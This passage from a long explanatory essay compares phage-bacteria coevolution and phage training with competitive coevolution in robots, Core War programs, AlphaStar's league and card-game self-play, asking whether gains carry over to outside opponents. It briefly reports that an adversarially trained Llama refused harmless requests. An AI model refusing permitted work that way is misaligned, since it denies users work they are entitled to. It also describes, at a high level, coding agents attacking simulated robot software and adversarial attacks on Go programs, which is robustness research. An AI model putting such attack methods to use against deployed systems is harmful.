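Decaestecker and colleagues also simulated a matching-allele contest to see what a time-shift test should find. When they compared single generations, the parasites that infected hosts best came from slightly in the hosts' future, and infectivity rose and fell in a regular cycle at greater distances in time. When they averaged over as many generations as a layer of mud contains, contemporary parasites infected best, as in the pond. Averaging over still more generations flattened the cycle. The choice of interval can therefore determine whether the test detects cycling, and the same problem can arise with a program's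 checkpoints if they are too far apart.

Parasites from the pond's more recent layers produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more, even though they infected no larger a share of contemporary hosts. Whether adaptation cycles or accumulates can therefore depend on which ability researchers measure.

### Opponents from other places

To find out whether a parasite's gains extend beyond its own hosts, biologists measure local adaptation in space. They collect hosts and parasites from several places and test every combination. If I(i, j) is the share of hosts from place j that parasites from place i can infect, the parasites' local adaptation is

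average of I(i, i) − average of I(i, j), where j is a different place from i.

Lanctot and colleagues made much the same comparison when they paired laser-tag players from the same training run and then from separate runs. A positive figure means that some of the parasites' gains work only on their own hosts. A figure of zero could mean either that the parasites gained equally against all hosts or that they gained nothing, and comparing them with their ancestors shows which is true.

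*Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) cites two meta-analyses, covering many species, which found that parasites tended to be better adapted to their local hosts where they travelled more widely than the hosts did. The usual explanation is that newcomers add genetic variation for selection to act on. Koskella and Parr add that local adaptation is more common in parasites than in hosts. It is far from universal, though, and two of the experiments below found none.

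Koskella and Parr combined tests across time and space, using the bacteria and phages that live inside horse chestnut leaves. In 2011 they collected leaves from eight trees in an Oxfordshire park each month from June to September. They tested 768 bacteria from the September leaves against 32 phage populations, one for each tree and month. The bacteria resisted phages from earlier months better than those from September, which is the pattern of escalation. They did so equally well whether the phages came from their own tree or another, and however much earlier the phages were.

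Earlier work on the same trees had found a different pattern in the phages, which were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past of their own tree and did worse against bacteria from much earlier in the season. It seems that the bacteria made general gains, while the phages' gains were local and temporary.

Another possible explanation for the bacteria's gains is that the mix of bacterial species in the leaves changed over the summer. If naturally resistant species replaced vulnerable ones, average resistance would have risen without any lineage becoming better defended. Koskella and Parr ruled out a simpler explanation, that the early leaves contained too few phages, by showing that phages from July infected July bacteria more readily than September bacteria.

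### A fixed opponent compared with one that adapts

Poullain and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the comparison between frozen and learning attackers. They took six phages that had each coevolved with *P. fluorescens* for two weeks and continued each one under two treatments for about 120 bacterial generations. In one, the phages and bacteria kept coevolving. In the other, the team moved only the phages at each transfer and gave them fresh copies of the original bacteria, so changes in the bacteria could not build up from one transfer to the next.

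The team then tested the phages on bacteria from the coevolving populations, excluding the bacteria each coevolved phage had evolved with. Coevolved phages could infect significantly more of these bacteria than their ancestors. Phages from the fixed host showed no such increase, although they grew faster than the others on the original bacteria. The coevolved phages also showed no local adaptation in which bacteria they could infect, since they infected about 32% of the bacteria from their own population and a similar share of the rest.

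Evolving against bacteria that kept adapting broadened the range of bacteria the phages could infect, and the gain carried over to bacteria they had never encountered. However, those bacteria all descended from the same stock and had evolved against closely related phages, so they were more like players from another training run than a program by another developer. They also all came from coevolving populations, which the fixed-host phages had not faced during the experiment. Even the coevolved phages failed to infect about two thirds of these bacteria.

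The team also tested 24 phages from each of two populations, one coevolved and one fixed-host, on 24 coevolved bacteria. The coevolved phages infected 4.5 bacteria on average and the fixed-host phages 0.5. Some coevolved phages infected none of the 24, while others infected as many as ten. Their ranges were nested, as the gene-for-gene model predicts, and phages with broader ranges tended to reduce bacterial growth less. According to the fitted line, the narrowest phages reduced the growth of bacteria they could infect by about 40%, and a phage with a range of ten by about 20%. Range explained only about a quarter of the variation in this reduction.

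Coevolution doesn't always broaden the range of opponents a parasite can overcome. Ford, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen*, made a similar comparison inside nematode worms. The pathogen *Staphylococcus aureus* evolved faster when a gut bacterium that suppresses it evolved alongside it than when it evolved in worms on its own. But its gains were not general. It became locally adapted, and time-shift tests showed fluctuating selection.

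*Trade-offs between receptor modification and fitness drive host-bacteriophage co-evolution* (2024) describes a phage that could initially infect two strains of bacteria. After it coevolved with one strain, its descendants could no longer infect the other. The paper suggests that different strains alter their surfaces in different ways, so a phage that adapts to one strain's changes can become less able to infect another. This is compatible with Poullain and colleagues' result, because their foreign bacteria all belonged to the strain that the phages had adapted to. Adaptation may improve performance against an opponent's relatives while reducing it against less similar opponents.

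### Training phages before use

Doctors sometimes treat infections with phages when antibiotics fail, but bacteria can evolve resistance to phages too. Some researchers therefore train a phage by letting it coevolve with the target bacterium in the laboratory, so that it meets likely forms of resistance before treatment begins.

In *Coevolutionary phage training leads to greater bacterial suppression*, Borin, Avrani and colleagues (2021) trained the phage lambda against *Escherichia coli* for 28 days, then released it on bacteria that had not evolved with any phage. The trained phage suppressed them about a thousandfold for three to eight times as long as its untrained ancestor did. A single mutation could make the bacteria fully resistant to the ancestor, but full resistance to the trained phage required several. Mutations that gave any resistance to the trained phage were also about 100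 times rarer, and they reduced the bacteria's fitness more.

When resistance requires a rarer mutation, it takes longer to appear but still appears, much as a persistent attacker with a lower success rate per attempt takes longer to succeed. About half the trained phages in this work evolved to use a second receptor and became far better at suppressing bacteria, while the other half improved only slightly.

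It might seem that the second receptor explained the whole gain. Borin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of bacterial suppression by phage cocktails, dual‐receptor generalists*, tested this with phages that covered the same two receptors but had different training:

- An early phage came from day 8 of coevolution, just after its lineage had learned to use both receptors.
- The trained phage came from the same population 20 days later.
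- A cocktail combined two specialists, one for each receptor. The specialists descended from the early phage and had spent 35 days on bacteria that the team replaced every day, so they had trained against a fixed opponent.

The early phage and the cocktail performed about equally well. In a direct comparison, the trained phage suppressed the bacteria better than the cocktail for 15 days and wiped them out in three of five flasks. Bacteria became highly resistant to the cocktail within one day. Where they survived the trained phage, they took more than ten days to become highly resistant, and in one flask they never did.

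The bacteria had resisted the cocktail by changing a transport protein in their inner membrane that lambda uses to get its DNA into the cell. This blocked the phages whichever receptor they used. The trained phage could get past the change, apparently because bacteria had evolved the same defence during its training. Borin and colleagues stress that nobody had to foresee this problem, since coevolution produced both the defence and the phage's way around it.

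That is good evidence for long training against an adapting opponent, but the opponent in the test was the original strain from the training, starting afresh, so it was likely to evolve the same defences again. In a smaller test, the team tried the phages on two existing mutants of a different strain of *E. coli*, each missing a gene for the transport protein. The trained phage infected these mutants about a quarter as efficiently as bacteria with the genes intact, compared with at most 5% for the other phages. The trained phage's counter to this defence therefore also worked in another strain, although the phage had already encountered the defence in training.

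Ngiam, Weynberg and Guo (2024), in *Evolutionary and co-evolutionary phage training approaches enhance bacterial suppression*, compared two ways of training a wastewater phage on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. For 30 days, they either replaced the bacteria daily, which kept the host fixed, or let the bacteria coevolve with the phage. The original phage suppressed the bacteria for about six hours, and phages trained on the fixed host did so for 12 hours. The coevolved phages killed only some of the bacteria in the first six hours, then suppressed the rest until the test ended at 24 hours.

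The team also collected bacteria that had survived each kind of phage. Ten survivors of the fixed-host phages from day 20 resisted every phage in the test, while ten survivors of the coevolved phages from the same day resisted only the original phage. Ngiam and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer coevolution. But the survivors of the coevolved phages were vulnerable even to the phages they had survived, so some of them may have escaped by chance or through a temporary change instead of a mutation.

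Bacteria that had become resistant to the original, untrained phage offer a more neutral test, because neither kind of training had produced them. For both kinds of training, six of ten resisted the later phages, so coevolution gave no advantage against these bacteria. The sample is small, and the experiment used only one pair of species.

The team also isolated a single phage from a coevolved population and mixed it with the original phage. The mixture suppressed the bacteria for only 6.4 hours, hardly longer than the original phage alone. The coevolved population may therefore have succeeded because it was varied, like the collected self-play versions in Balduzzi and colleagues' experiment.

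Later studies trained phages under other conditions. *Coevolutionary phage training and Joint application delays the emergence of phage resistance*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, reports that training also delayed resistance in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of lung infections. *Combining Evolutionary Steering and Coevolutionary Phage Training to Generate Predictable Phage-Antibiotic Synergy* (2026) found that adding the antibiotic erythromycin during 21 days of training changed how well the phages suppressed bacteria. Preliminary trials with another antibiotic, rifampicin, gave inconsistent results. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (2025) cautions that some bacteria quickly become irreversibly resistant, which leaves no series of adaptations for the phage to evolve against.

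### Where the comparison with trained models fails

A defence that a bacterium no longer needs can still slow its growth, so selection tends to remove it. A neural network of a given size, however, takes the same computation to run whatever it has learned. Its defences can have other drawbacks: the AdvGame version of Llama refused harmless requests, and the ninth Go defender lost general strength. But unlike natural selection, developers can decide to keep a defence despite its drawbacks.

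Developers can also bring old opponents back. A coevolving phage usually meets only the bacteria alive at the time, and it can lose an ability once the bacteria that made it useful have gone. Dormant eggs preserve some old genotypes and CRISPR spacers preserve fragments of old phage DNA, but neither exposes a population to its old enemies on demand. Long coevolution tends to turn into fluctuating selection, but a program that keeps training against its whole archive may cycle less than this suggests.

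The supply of new variants limits evolution, and training has no close parallel to this limit. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in whatever direction recent rewards favour, while a bacterium or phage needs a useful mutation or a gene from elsewhere. The trained lambda phage doubled its fitness by picking up a gene from the remains of an old virus in the bacterium's genome. *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* (2022) describes how differences in mutation, migration and sexual reproduction can put one side ahead. The side that falls behind in a flask may die out, as most of the phages facing CRISPR did, whereas developers can give more computation to a model that falls behind, as Tseng and colleagues did for their Go attackers.

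In nature, no one prepares hosts for rare parasites the way David Wu added rare positions to KataGo's training, and no parasite studies a host to find its weaknesses. A foreign parasite is a reasonable model of a separately trained program, but a poor model of a person who examines a finished system and plans an attack on it.

In phage training, a designer chooses the opponent and decides which phage to keep, but the phages continue to evolve after training ends. In Borin and colleagues' test, the specialists couldn't get past the bacteria's altered transport protein on the first day, but those that survived to the last day had evolved to do so. A deployed model with fixed weights can't recover like this until its developer trains it again.

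## Whether adaptation accumulates or cycles: evidence from evolved robots and programs

Computer scientists have studied the same dispute through artificial evolution since about 1990, and they can keep every past opponent in the contest indefinitely. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, such as programs or the neural networks that control robots. It scores each one and replaces the weakest with slightly altered copies of the best. In competitive coevolution, the scores come from contests between candidates, often from two populations that evolve at the same time.

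### Local, historical and global progress

A new candidate can be better than its ancestor against some opponents and worse against others. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, therefore distinguishes three kinds of progress by the opponents used for the comparison. Let s(x, T) be the average score of candidate x against a set of opponents T. A new candidate x′ improves on its ancestor x if

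s(x′, T) > s(x, T).

Progress is local if T contains only the current opponents, historical if T contains every opponent met so far, and global if T contains every possible opponent. Whether gains carry over to outside opponents is a question about global progress.

Selection directly produces only local progress, because a candidate survives by doing well against the opponents it faces. If past opponents are kept in the contest, local progress is also historical progress. Miconi points out that no similar method can guarantee global progress, because the contest would have to include opponents that nobody knows yet.

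Historical and global progress can even conflict. Suppose there are 100 possible opponents and a lineage has met ten of them. Candidate x beats eight of the ten but only 30 of the 100, while candidate y beats six of the ten and 70 of the 100. Selecting for results against past opponents keeps x and discards y. Meeting more opponents would eventually reveal the mistake, but the lineage might have to meet most of the 100 first.

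Sevan Ficici proved that a search for the highest average score can go wrong in this way even if it never discards information. A search for an equilibrium mixture is safer because, as Miconi explains, it never returns to a mixture that new information has displaced. But its current mixture may still have an undiscovered weakness, as the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors did in the five-move game.

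Researchers can't test a candidate against every possible opponent, but they can test it against opponents from a separate run. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, argue that testing within one run treats the training set as a test set. They evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, which competed for control of a cube. In one run, a population produced several champions that beat every champion sampled from the opposing side. A population in another run produced none that did so. Yet when Miconi and Channon tested both populations' champions against champions from both runs, the second population's champions did much better.

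The same experiments show that selecting for success against current opponents can eliminate a more general champion. Around generation 110 of a 500-generation run, one population had a champion that could beat every sampled champion from the other side, including those from later generations. It was replaced by a specialist that scored higher against the current opponent. The other side then evolved a counter to the specialist and took the lead.

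### Robots that went round in circles

An early success of coevolution involved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. Around 1990 Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks against a population of test lists, which evolved to expose the networks' errors. His best network needed only one more comparison than the best network known. Sorting networks have a natural standard of global progress, because they have to sort every possible list.

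Contests between robots have no such standard. In the mid-1990s Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller simulated pursuers and evaders and devised a way to plot how each generation's best individual performed against the best opponents of every earlier generation. This is the half of a time-shift grid that covers past opponents. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front and evaders at the sides or back, but both were specialized against their opponents' current tactics.

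Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, identified a complete cycle. They simulated two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera, while the prey could move twice as fast but sensed objects only a few centimetres away. Populations of 100 predators and 100 prey evolved for 100 generations, and the team repeated the experiment ten times. On average, neither side improved against the full set of opponents from its run. Both kept returning to the same few strategies:

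1. Predators chase the prey, which works against prey that stay still near a wall.
2. Prey respond by moving fast all the time, so the slower predators can't catch them.
3. Predators stop chasing and wait for the prey to come close.
4. Prey go back to staying still, where a waiting predator never reaches them, and chasing pays again.

In the best run, the prey evolved constant movement at generation 21, lost it 15 generations later, and evolved it again at generations 58 and 98. The robots had trained against an archive of the best opponents from the previous ten generations. This archive was probably too short to stop the cycle, since a strategy could last longer than ten generations and fill it.

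Cycling also depended on what the robots could sense. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a wide-angle camera, both sides improved over the generations without a longer archive. Their explanation is that prey with short-range sensors could refine an escape strategy only so far before they had to switch to another, whereas prey that could see the predator from a distance could keep improving the strategy they already used.

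*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) makes a similar argument about the size of a robot's neural network. Suppose a robot has learned to dodge left, and its opponent starts to block that side. If the network has no spare capacity, the robot can learn to dodge right only by losing some of its ability to dodge left, and the opponent can then switch back. Stanley and Miikkulainen let networks grow new neurons and connections so that a robot could learn the second skill and keep the first. In simulated duels, the growing networks developed more sophisticated strategies than networks of fixed size. On this account, a competitor that can keep its old skills need not cycle between strategies, even if the rules of the contest allow it.

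### The hall of fame

Another remedy is to make old skills useful again. Rosin and Belew (1997) proposed saving the best individual from every generation as a permanent opponent, in an archive they called the hall of fame. They tested their methods on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

Nolfi and Floreano returned to their original robots and drew each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations. The cycling largely stopped. The robots kept to one type of strategy and refined it, and by the end they beat most opponents from earlier generations. They also tended to do better than robots evolved in the ordinary way when the two groups competed. But this advantage was smaller than expected from the tests within each run, so part of the progress against earlier generations had not carried over to these contests.

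With the camera-equipped prey, the hall of fame again improved results within each run, particularly for the prey. But when robots evolved with the hall of fame competed against robots evolved without it, the latter tended to win. Miconi cites this as a case of an archive improving historical progress but damaging global progress. The evidence for damage is modest, because results varied widely between runs and the hall-of-fame predators did better against the other group's prey than against their own.

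A growing archive could plausibly hold back progress because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition, about a tenth after ten generations but only a hundredth after 100. The robots increasingly face the same old opponents and gain little from learning to beat new ones. If all the old champions are similar, the robots may also overfit to them.

### Progress over 100,000 generations

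In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) tried to select for general ability without a separate archive. They evolved 80 predators and 80 prey for 150,000 generations. In each phase of 100 generations, their generalist algorithm trains ten robots against ten opponents and then tests them against all 80. A robot that improves against the ten but gets worse against the other 70 is likely to lose its place. The other 70 serve as a validation set, which is used in machine learning to detect overfitting.

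The full version chooses ten opponents that differ in which robots can beat them, and gives extra credit for doing well against strong opponents. A simplified version omits both features. The plain algorithm, used for comparison, trains every robot against all 80 current opponents and holds none back.

The table gives the last generation at which Simione and Nolfi found significant progress. They measured historical progress by comparing a robot's results against earlier opponents with its results against contemporary ones. They measured what they call global progress by testing successive generations against opponents from generation 150,000.

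| Algorithm | Historical, predators | Historical, prey | Global, predators | Global, prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, full | 130,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Generalist, simplified | 140,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Plain | None | None | None | None |

The plain algorithm made no lasting progress in 150,000 generations, although the robots kept improving against their current opponents. Running evolution for longer therefore doesn't necessarily end cycling. Both generalist versions progressed for at least 80,000 generations. Progress may have continued after that, but too slowly to detect with only five runs of each algorithm.

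In these experiments, lasting progress did not require a hall of fame. But the generalist population itself retains some past robots, because a robot can stay in it until better ones displace it. Validating against held-back opponents is similar to testing on outsiders, except that the held-back robots belong to the same population and can share its weaknesses.

The opponents from generation 150,000 also descend from the same run, so the figures for global progress measure transfer only to later opponents in that lineage. But Simione and Nolfi tested for transfer between runs too. Final robots from the full version scored higher against opponents from the other two algorithms than against opponents from their own. The gains held against some unfamiliar opponents, though these were weaker than the ones the robots had trained against.

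In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) later compared a revised generalist algorithm with three archive methods. The first draws opponents at random from a complete hall of fame. Maxsolve\* limits the archive to 25,000 members and removes those that another member matches or outperforms across the phases of training. Archive\* lets ten separate populations contribute to one archive. The team ran each method ten times, with 75 billion simulation steps per run.

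All four methods produced progress overall, against both earlier and later opponents. Only the generalist algorithm improved in every phase, while the archive methods sometimes got worse. To compare runs, Nolfi and Pagliuca took the best predator and the best prey from each run and tested all 40 predators against all 40 prey. A predator's score approaches 1 if it catches the prey quickly and is 0 if it never does. The prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

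| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive\* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The hall of fame came last, but its robots still made long-term progress, so training against an archive does not always lead to stagnation. Nolfi and Pagliuca did not test the plain algorithm without an archive, so their comparison cannot show whether the hall of fame was better than no archive. They also used a more powerful learning method than the earlier studies.

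Even the best robots had weaknesses. Two generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods. Another generalist predator was also effective against most prey, but it was helpless against one prey from a different run, whose back-and-forth movement made it spin on the spot. As with KataGo, good results against most opponents did not rule out an easily exploited weakness, and in this case nobody had trained an attacker to find it.

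### Programs that fight in Core War

The robots in these cross-tests had the same bodies as their opponents and usually the same kind of training. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested evolved programs against programs that people had written. The name refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in place. Biologists use her as an image of species that must keep adapting to survive one another's adaptations.

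The programs compete in Core War, a game from 1984. Each program, called a warrior, is a short list of instructions in a simple language, Redcode. The simulator places the warriors at random positions in a shared memory of 8,000 cells and executes their instructions in turn. Any warrior can overwrite another's code, and the last one running wins. Some warriors scatter fatal instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for their opponents before attacking.

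Each run starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t, the system looks for a new warrior that does best in battles with all the earlier winners:

w_t = argmax over w of E[Fitness(w; {w₀, …, w_{t−1}})].

Here E is the average over random starting positions. At every step of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points, so a warrior scores more by staying alive and eliminating others. The earlier winners all fight in the same memory at once, unlike in fictitious play.

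The language model GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights never change, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. To keep the search from settling on one design, the system sorts warriors by memory use and by how many parallel processes they start, and keeps the best of each type. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, each round produced weaker warriors.

The team first tried a single round against fixed opponents, evolving a new warrior separately against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors could beat 89.1% of the human-written warriors, and beat or tie 96.3%. But training against one fixed program had produced specialists, and the average evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of the human-written ones.

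For the main experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran the full procedure 96 times, each time with a different human-written warrior as the starting opponent. They measured a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it could beat or tie one on one. Each run had trained directly against at most one of these, its starting opponent. The language model also probably had little skill at writing warriors to begin with, because those it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average.

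Average generality rose over the rounds. One warrior, chosen as an example of strong performance, beat 80% of the human-written programs and tied with another 4%. Because it was selected, its result can't be compared directly with the 27.9% average for specialists. This is clearer evidence of transfer than the robot experiments provide, because the opponents were written by people and not produced by another run of the same method.

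The team also varied K, the number of previous winners that each new warrior had to face. Increasing K from one to ten reduced the number of three-warrior cycles by 77%. Yet generality rose at every value of K, even when each warrior trained against only the latest winner, so a lineage can contain many cycles and still improve against outsiders. This may be because every search began with all the previous winners as material to modify, whatever the value of K, so a useful design could survive after its old opponents had left the training battles.

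The runs also converged in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues measured each warrior's behaviour by its scores against the 317 human-written programs. Over the rounds, warriors from the 96 runs increasingly did well and badly against the same programs, although their source code remained as varied as before. Within each run, behaviour also changed more slowly as the archive grew, partly because each new opponent then had less influence.

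Convergence suggests that there is a general way to play Core War well and that different lineages tend towards it. It could also mean that separately evolved warriors come to share weaknesses, as separately trained Go programs do. However, the convergence was weak and appeared only when the team combined many runs.

None of the human authors had designed their programs to beat these warriors. Such targeting can matter a lot. In the single-round experiment, evolving warriors against one fixed program usually produced one that could beat it. Kumar and colleagues don't report evolving new opponents against their most general warriors, so generality here means success against a varied set of existing opponents.

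### Coding agents that attack and defend robots

Another experiment with programs written by language models, reported in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had coding agents write attacks on simulated robots' software and defences against them. In each of eight generations, five attackers and one defender received their opponents' code and the results from the previous generation, then revised their own programs. The final programs ran without further help from a language model. The language models' weights stayed fixed, so only the code and the agents' notes changed.

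One robot was a car that had to drive 60 metres along a clear road. It reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in six. In the second generation, all five attacks stopped it from finishing. Different attacks had the same effect on the car's controls, so the defender wrote a program to take over at that point. In the third generation, the car reached its goal every time.

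That defence lasted only one generation, though it had looked general. The recovery program was designed to switch off under certain conditions. In the fourth generation, an attacker created those conditions and the car crashed. Later attacks increasingly targeted the defence itself. By the eighth generation, the car could complete its route despite attacks on its perception, route planning and emergency functions, but some other attacks still worked.

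The other robot was a humanoid that had to walk three metres. The team ran each attack once without a defence and three times with one. Of the 40 attacks, 30 stopped the undefended robot. With the defence, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 trials against those 30 attacks. It completed every walk when the defence ran without an attack, so the defence alone did not cause the failures.

The other ten attacks had failed to stop the undefended robot, yet the defended robot reached its goal in only 14 of 30 trials against them. Some of these attacks may have exploited the defence, or the undefended robot may have been lucky in its single trial against each. Either way, adding a defence did not reliably make the robot harder to stop.

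Individual repairs did work. After the defender tightened one check on the humanoid's sensor readings, the robot completed two of three walks under the attack that had previously made it fall. The program that assigned the attackers' roles then dropped that kind of attack and turned to other inputs. A defence can therefore stop one kind of attack without reducing the attackers' overall success if they have other kinds to try.

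Benaharon and colleagues studied only one lineage for each robot, and for only eight generations, far fewer than in the robot experiments above. They also didn't run a full time-shift test of the final defenders against attacks from every earlier generation, so it is unclear whether the defences accumulated while the attackers found new weaknesses, or whether some repairs reopened old ones. They recommend adding tests against past attacks, so that a new protection does not remove or conflict with an earlier one.

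## Whether the make-up of the opponent pool decides the outcome

Archives of past opponents helped some of the evolved robots and may have hindered others. Past versions may make poor opponents because the learner has already solved the problems they pose. Or the archives may have contained too few kinds of opponent, in which case a more varied pool would produce gains that carry over to more new kinds of opponent.

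Pools differ in how many opponents they hold, how strong those opponents are, and how differently they play. In the five-move game described earlier, a lineage that plays only rock, paper and scissors could add a thousand copies of each move to its pool and still lose every game to O. Adding a single copy of O would reveal the weakness. Strength is also a poor guide to which moves the pool lacks, because W, the only move that beats O, has the worst average result of the five.

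### AlphaStar's league

The usual template for a varied pool is the league that DeepMind built for AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The league's main agents trained against themselves and saved versions of the other agents. Two kinds of exploiter trained alongside them: main exploiters, which only had to beat the main agents, and league exploiters, which looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. An exploiter could succeed with a strategy that would fail against most players. DeepMind kept copies of the exploiters in the league, so the main agents had to learn to counter each such strategy and keep countering it.

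AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in ranked online games against people, placing above 99.8% of ranked players on the official ladder. It transferred impressively to outside opponents, but its agents had started by imitating human games, so we can't tell from this result how much the league contributed.

AlphaStar also drew opponents according to how well the learner was doing against them. One of its rules, which Ananda Kumar adopted for Exploding Kittens, gives an opponent the weight

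w = x(1 − x),

where x is the share of recent games that the learner has won against it. The weight peaks at 0.25 when the two are evenly matched and falls to 0.09 when the learner wins 90% of the time. An opponent that the learner always beats would get no weight at all, so Ananda Kumar set a minimum of 0.01 and also ignored the weights in 30% of draws.

This rule weights opponents only by difficulty. If the learner beats each of two opponents half the time, they get the same weight whether they play almost identically or completely differently. In AlphaStar's league, the variety had to come from the exploiters.

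### Adding outsiders to the pool

Outsiders took up more of the training in Ananda Kumar's experiments with the card game Exploding Kittens. Two players draw from a shuffled deck, and whoever draws the exploding card without a card to defuse it loses. Most of the agents began by copying several simpler agents, their teachers. Each agent then played 1.25 million games against a pool of fixed opponents and its own snapshots. By the end of a run, the pool had gained about 125 snapshots, alongside at most 30 fixed opponents.

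The table shows the five training recipes. GRPO and PPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms. The third column covers the last tenth of training, and the fourth gives the average win rate of two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, against agents trained with each recipe. The last column gives those agents' average place in a playoff among the 20 best agents, ranked by how many of the others they beat.

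| Teachers | Fixed opponents in the pool | Games against fixed opponents (%) | Language models' win rate (%) | Average place in playoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five algorithms and a rule-based bot | 30 | Not recorded | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| The same, with the 40% floor | 30 | 58 | 7.3 | 17.7 |
| Six GRPO checkpoints | 26 | 31 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| Six PPO checkpoints | 26 | 28 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| None | 1 | 3 | 12.4 | 10.0 |

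The first two recipes differ only in the floor, a setting that restricts the draw to fixed opponents 40% of the time. Language models won half as often against agents trained with the floor. Those agents also beat the random player and the rule-based bot more often, but they dropped several places in the playoff.

Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent which mostly meets its own snapshots learns to beat strong players that resemble it, while one that keeps meeting fixed opponents learns to handle unfamiliar play. Testing this would require training with several floors, which Ananda Kumar did not do. Each recipe was also run with only one random seed, so some of the difference between the first two rows could be luck.

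The other rows don't fit the explanation well. Agents without teachers played only 3% of their late games against a fixed opponent, the random player, yet the language models won less often against them than against agents from the first recipe. A more varied set of fixed opponents didn't clearly help either. The first recipe's pool came from five algorithms and a bot, while the third recipe's fixed opponents were all GRPO checkpoints, but the third recipe's agents did better both in the playoff and against the language models. The two recipes also had different teachers, so the pool may not explain the difference.

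All four outside opponents were also weak. Qwen3-30B won half its games against the random player, and Gemma-4-31B won 66%. The rule-based bot was apparently weaker than the random player, since both language models and all 20 trained agents beat it more often. The fixed opponents in the pool were mostly weak too, because the teachers had trained only against random play. Agents trained with the floor may therefore have learned to exploit weak play, which would help against these outside opponents but not against a strong one.

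The same agent could achieve both kinds of success. The playoff champion, which came from the third recipe, beat all 19 of its rivals and won 92.2% of its games against the language models. The three agents trained with the floor won 92.5 to 92.8% of theirs, a difference well within the margin of error of about four points. They did clearly better than the champion against the random player and the bot.

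Among the 20 agents, those that placed higher in the playoff did not tend to do better against the language models (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.12). The agents had no consistent order even among themselves. Besides the circles of three mentioned in the first section, there were 26 pairings out of 190 in which the lower-rated agent clearly won.

### Replacing self-play with one fixed opponent

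Two other studies seem to support the opposite conclusion, since agents trained against a fixed outside opponent did worse than agents trained by self-play. The first, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026), compared three ways of choosing training opponents for a card game in which four players race to empty their hands. One agent trained against its current version, another against a mixture of its current version and up to 20 saved checkpoints, and the third only against Smart, a fixed set of hand-written rules.

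The table gives each agent's win rate when three copies of a test opponent filled the other seats. An average player would win 25% of the time. Random chooses any legal move, and Greedy plays the weakest cards it can.

| Opponents in training | Against Random (%) | Against Greedy (%) | Against Smart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 90.1 | 64.8 | 43.5 |
| Current and past versions | 88.7 | 61.6 | 40.6 |
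| Smart only | 83.9 | 55.4 | 37.8 |

Training only against Smart produced the worst results, even against Smart itself. Patwa thinks this is because Smart is deterministic, so games keep reaching the same few situations and the learner sees too little of the game. Past versions offer more variety, but the learner spends time on mistakes it has already learned to exploit. Patwa expects that this variety might help with longer training.

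The differences between the first two rows are small. Each figure comes from 1,000 games and a single training run, so chance could easily account for a gap of three points. But the current version also had the advantage with a second learning algorithm, by four to six points.

The comparison also favoured self-play by giving it more decisions to learn from, an advantage unrelated to the quality of the opponents. All three agents trained for the same number of games, but in self-play the learner controlled all four seats and learned from every decision. Against Smart it controlled only one seat, so it had roughly a quarter as many decisions.

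Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, taught a language model with 4 billion parameters to play simple games and compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. The expert was a search program for tic-tac-toe and an exact equilibrium strategy for Kuhn poker, a game with three cards.

The model trained against the expert did better at tic-tac-toe. On a scale where 100 is the best possible score, it scored 88 when moving first and 42 when moving second, while the self-play model scored 75 and 32. But the test opponents were the same search program it had trained against and a stronger version of it. In games it had not trained on, it did worse than the self-play model. It scored 20 and 6 in Connect Four, compared with 31 and 15 for the self-play model, and 12 instead of 30 in a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi.

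The poker model trained against the equilibrium strategy scored slightly lower against that strategy than the self-play model did, and it scored zero in every game other than poker. An equilibrium strategy is unbeatable on average, but it was a poor training opponent. It never adapts, so it never exploits a player's growing predictability, while an opponent that keeps learning can.

Yuan and colleagues describe these results as overfitting to a static opponent. But their evidence is mostly about transfer to other games, and they didn't test the tic-tac-toe models against a different type of tic-tac-toe player.

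### Why outsiders help in one study and not in the others

Ananda Kumar added outside opponents to self-play, whereas Patwa and Yuan and colleagues replaced self-play with a single outside opponent. Even with the floor, the Exploding Kittens agents still played about 40% of their late games against their own snapshots and the rest against opponents from a group of 30. A learner can benefit from some games against a fixed opponent but still do badly if it plays only that opponent.

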